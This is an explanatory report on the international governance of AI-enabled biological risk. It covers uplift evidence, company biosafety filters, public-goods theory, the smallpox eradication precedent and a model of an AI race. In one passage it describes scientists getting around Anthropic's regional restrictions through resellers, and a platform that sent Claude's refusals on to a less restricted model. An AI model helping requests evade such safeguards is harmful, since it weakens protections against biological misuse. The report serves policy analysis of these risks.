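# Collective action problems in the international governance of AI-enabled biological risk

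## How AI changes biological risk, and who would have to act

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence helps someone cause harm with a biological agent, such as a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. AI could do this by giving people know-how they lack or by making new designs possible. Much of biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge, material or equipment can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that helps a hospital laboratory work out why an experiment failed can give the same help to anyone else who asks, so the risk is hard to remove without losing the benefit. Governments, AI companies and firms that sell synthetic DNA can all take precautions, but each pays for its own, while the protection reaches people everywhere, including those who paid nothing.

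### Two kinds of AI tool

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and images on almost every subject. In biology, they explain published work and help plan and troubleshoot experiments. Biological design tools are narrower AI models, trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. Using them has usually required enough training to know what to ask for and what to do with the result.

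Over 50 specialists from universities, industry and government compared the risks from general AI models and biological design tools at a Washington meeting in June 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), an account of the meeting by the Federation of American Scientists, one of its hosts, reports that several participants thought general models let more people attempt sensitive work. Others were more concerned about design tools, which may extend what skilled people can do. A safeguard against one danger can miss the other. For example, a chatbot that refuses beginners' questions does not stop an expert from using a specialised tool on a private computer.

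A few large companies build the leading general models, whereas biological design tools come from all over the world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Only a small share of these tools looks dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that governments set up in 2023, reports that the analysts behind the count examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found high potential for misuse in 13 of them (23%). Eight of those 13 were fully open source, so anyone could obtain them. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's capacity for misuse and how freely its makers shared it. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which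 only 3% had safeguards of any kind.

AI design tools have advanced from single proteins to whole genomes. Researchers have used them to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. No published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed the result experimentally. Chan and colleagues also warn against assuming that a sequence is dangerous because it is new, since it would need several further properties before it could cause large-scale harm.

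The boundary between general AI models and specialised biological software is becoming less clear. AI agents, which are general models that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now run this software for users who give instructions in ordinary language. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, warns that the combination may have capabilities that testers would miss by examining each part alone. Most current tests examine the parts separately. There is little research on how much these combinations help beginners, so the concern currently rests more on what the systems have been observed to do than on what people have achieved with them.

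### What tests and incidents have found

In 2025 three leading developers released models with extra safeguards, chiefly filters on what users ask and what the model answers, because they were unsure how much the models increased biological risk. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that they were. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had crossed the company's threshold. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning in the company's own evaluations. These decisions show that the companies could no longer rule out serious risk through their tests, but they do not establish that a novice with one of these models could make a weapon.

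The companies have since described their positions differently. Helen King, a vice president of Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company had not yet reached the critical level at which it would withhold a model that lacked adequate protection. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user, but says it cannot give the same assurance about its current ones. The two statements are hard to compare because each company sets its own threshold and runs most of the tests against it.

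Researchers try to measure the effect directly with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI and without it, usually with the internet as the alternative. The early results were reassuring. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild improvement, too small to tell from chance, and an exercise by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Both used models that are now several generations old. Later work has split along a line between the desk and the laboratory bench:

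- On eight sets of computer-based tasks in a 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.
- On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists who answered questions in their own specialities.
- In a randomised trial with 153 novices who did physical laboratory work, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly raise the number who completed the tasks, though it brought modest gains on the way.

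Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does help, but mainly with digital work. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for that view, but it was too small for its statistically non-significant result to rule out a moderate effect. The participants were also beginners. People with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers.

Better evidence is slow to arrive, partly for legal reasons. A realistic test of whether a model can help develop biological weapons could itself break national law or the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers substitute similar but harmless tasks. States often classify what they know. Models also change faster than researchers can study them. One participant at the Washington meeting pointed out that research which shaped policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models built in 2022.

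In September 2026, two AI companies described incidents on their own services. One was Google, whose Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 8 September. According to Nathan Paxton, a biosecurity specialist writing later that month in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, the report's biological case involved a single user who tried to produce a guide to developing a bioweapon.

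Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving venoms and toxins. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. They reached Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, often through resellers, and several hid their identity or the nature of their work. In one virus case, the filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known catastrophic weapons, not to judge new research with a plausible medical purpose.

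Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read the Anthropic findings before their release, called them "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. However, Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable it had seen and withheld the names of countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. It said it closed the accounts in the toxin cases because they had breached its regional rules. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The incidents are good evidence that state-supported laboratories want these models and can get access to them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether anyone is building a weapon.

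### The dispute over how much AI adds

James Lewis (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He describes biological weapons as "easy to create, but hard to use" and says they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and liable to infect the attacker. He grants that AI makes it easier to design more sophisticated weapons, but he thinks it changes neither the practical difficulty of using them nor the reasons not to. Paxton partly agrees, calling such weapons operationally unpredictable and slow compared with others.

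Lewis's evidence is that states have built stockpiles of biological weapons and almost nobody has used them. He counts two exceptions, an attack on a salad bar and one on a subway car, but omits Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Use has still been rare, and any estimate of the risk should start from that record. But the record comes mostly from governments, which have their own populations to protect, and from decades in which few people had the skills. It is a weaker guide to a small group that does not care whether it survives. It also does not cover accidents, which become more likely if AI speeds up hazardous research that nobody intends as a weapon.

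Other doubters also reach a low estimate, but their reason conflicts with Lewis's. They hold that biological weapons are hard to make because an attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and rarely write down. The trial with 153 novices supports this view. If they are right, AI would have to remove a real obstacle that is still mostly in place, whereas Lewis's view would mean that this obstacle was never large and the protection has come from something else.

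Others think AI is reducing the need for hands-on expertise. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites tests in which biosecurity experts got strikingly detailed suggestions from public chatbots, and fears that long-standing barriers to attack may fall. Chan and colleagues discuss an analysis with a stronger conclusion, that the tacit-knowledge barrier was overstated from the start and that current models can accurately guide a user through demanding laboratory work. Such evidence shows that the information is available and often correct, but not that a beginner would carry it out successfully. An expert tester can also recognize a good answer that a beginner would miss.

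The findings support a large effect of AI on work at a computer and a smaller, uncertain effect on work with physical material. The evidence on physical work also goes out of date fastest, since the main laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. This uncertainty affects cooperation because governments and companies that estimate the danger differently will disagree about how much to do about it, even if they all want to reduce it.

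### From an idea to physical material

No AI model produces a biological agent by itself. Broadly, a person forms an intention, gathers information or a design, obtains physical material, and works with it in a laboratory. Different organisations control these steps, as the table shows. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, a critical control point because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. A supplier can check orders and customers before shipping, however the design was produced.

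| Who | What they control | Where their control ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Access to general models, refusals, filters, the monitoring of accounts | At other companies' models, and at copies of their own that they have made public |
| Builders of biological design tools | The training data, and who may use the tool | At any version that users have already downloaded |
| DNA suppliers | Whether to fill an order | At orders that customers place elsewhere |
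| Laboratories and their funders | Which experiments go ahead, and who handles dangerous material | At the door of the institution, and with insiders who abuse their access |
| States | Law, research money, exports, disease surveillance, medicines and vaccines | Mostly at the border |

Specialists at the Washington meeting favoured defences at several of these points at once, because any one of them can fail. They also complained of fragmented responsibility. One difficulty is that each party sees only part of the same activity. An AI company may read a researcher's questions without knowing what biological materials the laboratory holds. The laboratory's safety committee knows about the materials but doesn't see the questions, and a DNA supplier sees only an order. Anthropic observes that AI providers now have a view of real-world use that governments lack. To combine what they know, organisations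 would have to share information across companies, professions and countries, which commercial and state secrecy makes difficult.

### Why one country's rules fall short

Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one party's use leaves no less for others. The absence of an epidemic is a public good, whereas a dose of vaccine is not, because giving it to one person leaves one fewer for everyone else. If a precaution in one country prevents an outbreak, it protects people in every country the outbreak would have reached, and a country cannot reserve that protection for those who helped pay for it.

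Public goods often give rise to a collective action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest reach a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries can each adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 3 units and brings 1 unit of safety to every country, including itself. If all ten adopt it, each receives 10, pays 3 and is 7 ahead. A country that drops out still receives 9 from the others and pays nothing, which leaves it 9 ahead instead of 7. But if every country drops out for this reason, each ends with zero. In practice, though, a country that expects to suffer badly in an outbreak may find a safeguard worth adopting whatever the others do.

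The first obstacle to containing the danger through national action is that models cross borders. Anthropic, an American company, restricts where it offers service, yet scientists abroad used its models through servers in the United States. The operator of one platform in the Anthropic cases was back within days of a ban, and when Claude refused a request, the platform's software sent it to another developer's model with looser rules. A government that imposed strict duties on its own AI firms would face the same problem wherever a comparable model was available from abroad. The problem would be worse with an open-weight model, because its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

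Orders for DNA cross borders too. A national screening law binds only the suppliers within its reach, so a customer may be able to buy elsewhere. An outbreak that begins in a country with lax rules can also spread to countries with exemplary ones.

National measures are still useful. Early detection, cleaner indoor air, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and vaccine stockpiles protect the population that pays for them, whether a disease comes from a weapon, an accident or nature, so governments have a self-interested reason to buy them. Preventive measures, such as controls on AI models and DNA suppliers, provide more of their benefit to other countries and depend more on what those countries do. Rich countries can also protect themselves better if prevention fails, which may weaken their motive to pay for it and leaves poorer countries more exposed.

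## What kind of shared good biological safety is

Countries' contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions helps the climate equally wherever it happens, but an infectious disease remains a threat to everyone until every country has eliminated it. This difference affects how many countries must act and what a country gains by leaving the work to others. Biological safety has parts of both kinds, so an arrangement that suits one part may fail for another.

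### Three ways for contributions to add up

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each party provides. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are important in practice. Suppose that n states contribute the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and that X is the amount of the good they all enjoy. He compared three rules:

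- Sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every contribution adds to the total.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The state that contributes least sets the level for all.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Only the largest contribution counts.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, applied these rules to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). States face a harder problem than citizens do, because no world government can tax them or make them keep an agreement.

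In the earlier example, the shared good was the sum of the ten countries' efforts. Each safeguard cost the country that adopted it 3 but was worth only 1 to that country, so no country would adopt one alone. More generally, if a unit of the good costs c and is worth b to each of n countries, the group should buy it whenever nb is greater than c, but a single country will buy it only if b is greater than c.

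Now suppose the good is a vaccine platform, a method that manufacturers can quickly adapt to new diseases. One state values the platform at 20 and can build it for 10, so it pays for the work alone and the other nine get the knowledge free. In Barrett's notation, a state will probably supply such a good if B₁ > C, where B₁ is the benefit to the state that gains most and C is the whole cost. He thinks polio vaccines met this condition because the United States stood to gain so much. Vaccines against tropical diseases often do not, because the countries that suffer most from those diseases are poor. If the states' combined benefit exceeds the cost but no single state's benefit does, they have to share the cost, as European governments did to build the physics laboratory CERN.

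Suppose a weakest-link good depends on closing ten routes that an attacker could use, one in each of ten states. If each state independently closes its route with probability 0.9, all ten are closed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If one state then makes its own route perfectly secure while the other nine stay at 0.9, that probability rises only to about 0.39. If the other nine never fail, the same improvement raises it from 0.9 to 1. A state therefore gains more from the same spending when it can rely on the others.

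The vaccine platform was the easiest of the three to get, but Hirshleifer concluded that under-supply tends to be worse for best-shot goods like it than for sums of efforts, and milder for weakest-link goods. He reasoned that a state that neglects a weakest-link good lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it cannot leave the job to the others. With a best-shot good, several capable states may each wait for another to act, and the one that does act considers only its own benefit. Suppose the state with the vaccine platform could improve it for a further 10, and the improvement would be worth 8 to that state and 2 to each of the other nine. The state would not make the improvement, because its own benefit would be less than the 10 it spent, even though the total benefit to the group would be 26.

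*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in experiments where people took turns contributing, and the results strongly confirmed them. However, the optimistic prediction for weakest-link goods assumes that all parties want the good and can contribute, which is often untrue of states.

### AI safety as a global public good

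In 2024 several international statements on AI described safety, or the knowledge behind it, as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) reviews these statements and assesses how useful the description is. The 16 researchers came from institutions in several countries, including Britain, China and the United States. They distinguish the good itself, such as the absence of catastrophic failures, from the tools that help supply it. Protection from a catastrophe reaches everyone, but computing power and specialist staff are scarce, and those who have them can withhold them. A government can therefore support AI safety in general while keeping its best safety tools to itself.

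Blomquist and colleagues also see drawbacks in describing safety this way. Calling it everybody's responsibility may let the few companies and states that build the most capable systems avoid some of their own. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so governments hesitate to share it with rivals.

They find all three of Hirshleifer's types within AI safety. Common standards for assessing models need many contributors. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would be a best shot. The same mixture appears in the governance of AI-enabled biological risk:

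| Part of the response | Closest type | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI models and biological design tools | Weakest link | An attacker may not find the gap |
| Disease surveillance | Weakest link | Each extra site still improves the chance of early detection |
| Research on vaccines and drugs | Best shot | The doses themselves are private goods |
| Shared methods for evaluating models | Best shot | A method is worth more when more developers use it |

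Disease surveillance resembles a weakest-link good in that an outbreak can begin anywhere. When the respiratory disease SARS emerged, the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. Barrett notes that China had no legal duty to report it, since the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. When surveillance fails in the country of origin, other countries can still detect the disease on arrival, though later, so in this respect surveillance is closer to a sum of efforts.

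A country's willingness to take part in surveillance also depends on what it gets in return. The Center for Health Security (2023), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, argued that pandemic preparedness cannot succeed if poorer countries expect to receive vaccines last. Better surveillance and shared samples help to produce those vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most low- and middle-income countries could not get enough doses. One laboratory may be enough to discover how to make a vaccine, but somebody still has to manufacture, pay for and deliver each dose.

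Shared evaluation methods are harder to classify. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that about 25 experts at a 2025 workshop in Paris called for institutions to work together on measuring AI's effect on biosecurity. One excellent test could serve every developer, which makes its design a best shot. But Blomquist and colleagues treat assessment standards as a joint effort, because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. Both views seem right, but the first applies to designing a test, which a single team can do, and the second to adopting it, since results are comparable only when developers use the same test. Developers have less reason to converge on a strict test than drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, because the test may delay their products.

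### Whether one gap defeats access controls

Access controls are the part of AI-bio governance that people most readily call a weakest link. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) explains why some tools may need them. A tool that predicts how deadly or transmissible an emerging virus is could guide vaccine development, but could also help someone design a more harmful variant. The 2025 position paper *Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation* proposes an international registry that would classify such models by risk and restrict the most capable to vetted organisations. The obvious objection is that an attacker refused one tool will use another. Gaps are likely because biological design tools take less computing power to train than large language models and their makers often release them openly, as *Towards Responsible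 Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out.

Barrett applies the weakest-link view to defence against bioterrorism as a whole. He argues that if someone releases a pathogen in any country, all the others are vulnerable. Since no government can count on the others to stop an attack, he thinks each has a further reason to spend on vaccine stockpiles for its own people instead of on prevention. His argument applies to diseases that spread from person to person, but is much weaker for toxins, which mainly harm the people exposed to them.

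Even for contagious diseases, one gap does not make all other controls worthless. Suppose there are ten equally useful tools, and an attacker who does not know which of them have controls can try three before giving up or being caught. The attacker fails only if all three have controls:

| Tools with controls | Chance that the attacker fails |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 8% |
| 8 of 10 | 47% |
| 9 of 10 | 70% |
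| 10 of 10 | 100% |

An attacker who could try all ten tools would always find the gap, which is the pure weakest-link case. If the attacker could try only one, each new control would raise the attacker's chance of failure by the same amount, as in a sum of efforts. Most real attackers probably fall between these extremes, so in this example partial coverage helps, but the last few controls help most. Economists call goods of this intermediate kind "weaker-link" goods, and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable institutions can produce more cooperation on them than states would achieve separately.

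Partial coverage is less useful when attackers can easily find the models and tools it misses. In the Anthropic cases, one platform passed refused requests to another developer's model, so its users did not have to search. Many of the riskiest tools are open source, so they are not hidden either. But a person who finds a tool may not be able to use it, and repeated attempts create more chances of detection. Partial controls should therefore work better against isolated beginners than against a state laboratory with staff and time.

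Controls that only cause delay can also be worthwhile, because defenders can use the time to prepare. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* suggests restricting the narrow category of training data that gives models the most dangerous design abilities. According to BlueDot, this could delay misuse by a meaningful amount of time, but nobody is doing the research needed to confirm it.

### How countries eradicated smallpox

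Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and its eradication was a weakest-link good in the strict sense. While any country still had the virus, travellers could carry it back to the rest. The main account of the costs is *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history of the campaign, which campaign veterans helped write.

The Soviet Union proposed a global smallpox programme to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, in 1958. The assembly approved it unanimously the next year but provided no special funds. Until 1966, at most one medical officer at WHO headquarters and four or five in the field worked specifically on smallpox. Brazil, which had the most cases in the Americas, and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes, as Cohen (2019) recounts in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review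 of the campaign's lessons for malaria.

In 1966 the assembly agreed, by a very narrow margin, to spend $2.4 million a year on eradicating smallpox. The intensified programme began on 1 January 1967, when the disease was still endemic in 31 countries or territories. It was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million of them. The last naturally occurring outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977, and the assembly endorsed the finding that smallpox had been eradicated in May 1980.

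From 1967 to 1979 the smallpox eradication programme cost about $298 million. Countries where smallpox was endemic paid roughly $200 million, and international sources paid $98 million, twice the original forecast. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, breaks down the international share. About $34 million came from the WHO's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. The largest additional contributions from governments were $25.0 million from the United States, $15.7 million from Sweden and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure is probably too low, because most of the Soviet help was vaccine, more than 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979, and the accounts valued donated vaccine at about half what it cost to produce in industrialised countries.

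Judging by estimated costs, poor countries had more to gain from smallpox eradication than rich ones. The disease cost developing countries over $1 billion in 1967, compared with about $350 million for industrialised countries. But nearly all of the larger figure was an estimate of the output lost when people died. Developing countries spent only about $70 million on vaccination and treatment. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home but were still paying to vaccinate their populations in case it returned. Eradication would let them stop, so they had a financial reason to help poorer countries eliminate it too.

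Smallpox eradication saved far more than it cost. The official history cites an estimate that the United States recovers all its contributions every 26 days, but the history's own figures, $25 million in contributions and costs of $150 million a year before eradication, suggest about two months. Barrett's chapter gives a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1 for the world as a whole, but it counts only the $98 million of international money as a cost. Including the endemic countries' own spending lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1.

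Barrett concludes that the main obstacle in some poor countries was a lack of means. International money, often in small amounts, helped to remove it. In western and central Africa, governments paid their staff, the WHO paid for petrol and vehicle repairs, and the United States supplied almost everything else. The WHO also persuaded countries to rely less on mass vaccination and more on finding outbreaks and vaccinating around them, which made better use of limited resources.

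Some countries also had less reason to prioritize smallpox. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, the common form was mild and killed few people. Ethiopia had the same mild form, and *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of disease elimination, notes that famine was a much bigger problem there. The United States paid nearly $2 million to lease helicopters for the Ethiopian campaign.

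In his 2006 chapter, Barrett writes that the last infected country has very strong incentives to eliminate the disease, because it can then stop vaccinating. But The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes him as saying that the last country considers only its own benefit, and that immunity in other countries makes elimination less attractive to it. These views are compatible because the last country may gain more than it spends, but much less than the world gains. Other countries therefore have good reason to pay if it hesitates.

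Even so, the money nearly ran out. The programme's director, Donald Henderson, wrote in February 1976 that he could not fund the work in Ethiopia beyond April or May, although it was then the only country known to have smallpox. Staff had to make personal and often repeated appeals for each voluntary contribution. UNICEF stopped contributing after 1972 because it was disappointed with an earlier malaria campaign. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds the funding shortage puzzling because in theory donors should not have been tempted to free-ride. In his earlier chapter he suggested that governments did not understand how much they stood to gain. If voluntary funding almost failed when the returns were this high, it is unlikely to be reliable for safeguards whose benefits are harder to measure.

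### Where the smallpox comparison misleads

Smallpox reached people without immunity only by chance, and health workers could leave some areas thinly covered for a time while they concentrated on the outbreaks they found. In western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries were free of the disease within two years, partly because it spread less easily than most experts had thought. A human attacker can study the defences and choose the country or AI model with the weakest ones, so average coverage gives less protection against an attacker than it did against smallpox.

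Smallpox was also unusually easy to detect. It caused a distinctive rash, had no known animal host, and did not spread from people without symptoms. Independent commissions visited 63 countries to confirm that it had gone, which gave other governments the confidence to stop vaccinating. Misuse of an AI model can look like ordinary research, so a government would find it much harder to show that its safeguards had no gaps.

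Eradication also had an end point. The official history reports that most countries and international agencies struggled to stay interested in smallpox for more than five or six years. But access controls would have to last as long as the tools remained dangerous and cover new tools as developers released them, so no donor could expect to recover its money by ending them.

Success against smallpox created a vulnerability. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so fewer people would be immune if someone deliberately released the virus. Some governments have since paid to stockpile vaccine and to vaccinate emergency workers.

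The most important difference may be in what governments want. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the smallpox programme during the Cold War, and neither had to share a technology it wanted to keep from the other. With AI, the leading states are competing over the technology itself. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises some countries for treating AI as a resource for strategic competition and putting their own security ahead of global common goods. Money and expert advice can help a country that wants to monitor disease or check DNA orders but cannot afford to. They will do much less to persuade a country that could control its AI models but expects to fall behind its rivals if it does.

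## Free-riding and the cost of acting first

A country or company that can afford a safeguard may still decline to adopt it, and the remedy depends on the reason. It may be free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. It may want to avoid a first-mover cost, which is the loss from adopting a safeguard before its rivals do and lasts only until they follow. Or it may be racing because it expects to gain from being ahead, and the safeguard would slow it down.

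Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to delay a model for two months to test it for biological misuse. If it skips the tests because other companies' precautions already keep the world fairly safe, it is free-riding. If it would like to run the tests but expects to lose customers to a rival that releases sooner, it faces a first-mover cost, and a rule that delayed both companies would solve its problem. If it is racing to take the rival's customers, it gains most by skipping the tests while the rival runs them, so it would be tempted to break the rule. A company can have all three motives at once, and outsiders usually see only its decision.

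### Two games with the same first-mover cost

Two simple games show why the motive matters. Parties A and B each decide whether to adopt a safeguard. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B adopts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A holds back** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains 1 by holding back whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B adopts and 1 instead of 0 if B holds back. B is in the same position, so both hold back and end with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both adopted. Trust does not help, because A would hold back even if it were certain that B would adopt. The incentive to hold back when the other adopts could come from free-riding or from racing.

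In an assurance game, a party that holds back while the other adopts gets only 2:

| | B adopts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will adopt with probability p, it expects 3p from adopting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from holding back. Adopting is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one half. With the same payoffs, two parties will therefore both adopt or both hold back depending on whether they trust each other to adopt.

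In both games, a party that adopts alone gets 0 instead of 1, so a company that says it would lose by acting alone may be telling the truth. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 for holding back would make adoption the better choice. In the assurance game, good evidence that the other party will adopt is enough without a penalty.

The parties can impose the penalty themselves if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each adopts until the other holds back, and then never adopts again. A party that cheats gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in each. If the parties value each round at a fraction d of the one before, neither gains by cheating as long as d is at least one third. But this works only if they can detect cheating and no single round decides the contest.

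### Why developers and states may do too little

The argument that AI developers and states will under-provide biological safeguards has four premises:

1. Safeguards cost the adopter money, time or customers.
2. Most of the benefit goes to others, and neither liability nor reputation returns enough of it to the adopter.
3. No single state gains enough to pay for adequate safeguards alone.
4. Others do not follow early movers, so the early movers' losses last.

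*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a similar argument about preparing for AI failures in general. The benefits of preparation spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows development, limits a product's use or keeps emergency capacity in reserve. Under both arguments, some actors may still act, but their combined effort will be too small.

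The cost of safeguards depends heavily on whom they are meant to stop. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its 2025 biological protections alone and "at reasonable costs". Those protections target people with modest resources and expertise. Stopping well-funded teams is harder. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND. RAND judged that level 5, which should withstand the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". For DNA suppliers, each check adds expense to a product that customers can buy elsewhere.

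Reputation offsets some of the disadvantage of acting first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that when recruits choose the company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect. However, this is one participant's account, and the mechanism favours practices that outsiders can judge. Few job applicants could tell a good biological filter from a poor one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that applicants may cite a practice to show that they would fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance.

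Liability gives a company a more direct reason to prevent harm. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone will not ensure safety. Liability for a biological attack would be limited because victims would have to show that a particular model had contributed to the attack, and because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

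The premise about states is weaker than it seems, because a pandemic would also harm large states. Under Barrett's test, a state that received a quarter of the world's benefit from a safeguard would pay for it alone if the total benefit exceeded four times the cost. Measures that prevented a severe pandemic could easily meet that condition. But this reasoning applies better to vaccines than to national controls on AI, which leave gaps abroad and may weaken a state against a rival if they slow its companies. Chatham House, a British policy institute, sees no incentive for the United States to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home if it wants to. By November 2026, according to Amodei, a White House accord had advocated placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, so the government was paying some attention to the risk. But it had not shown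 that it would accept a large competitive loss to reduce it.

Other companies have at least partly followed early movers. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), though many of the measures were voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from leading developers. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice.

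Companies and governments have copied each other's plans and disclosure practices more than expensive safeguards. Some AI companies built biological filters similar to Anthropic's, but only 3% of the specialised biological tools in the survey cited earlier had any safeguards. Governments have copied one another less than companies have. Chatham House observes that the "Brussels Effect", in which other countries adopt EU standards, has not yet appeared in AI. The argument that safeguards will be under-provided is therefore least convincing for cheap safeguards at leading companies, and most convincing for safeguards that are expensive or cause long delays.

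Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point was, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty in biology. Anthropic had hoped that when its models crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the results were ambiguous, and Anthropic concluded that its own doubts were a weak argument for industry-wide action.

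### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams in which the first to build a very powerful AI gains a decisive advantage. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

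Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is larger, skill matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now less likely to succeed if it does. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More rivals and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous.

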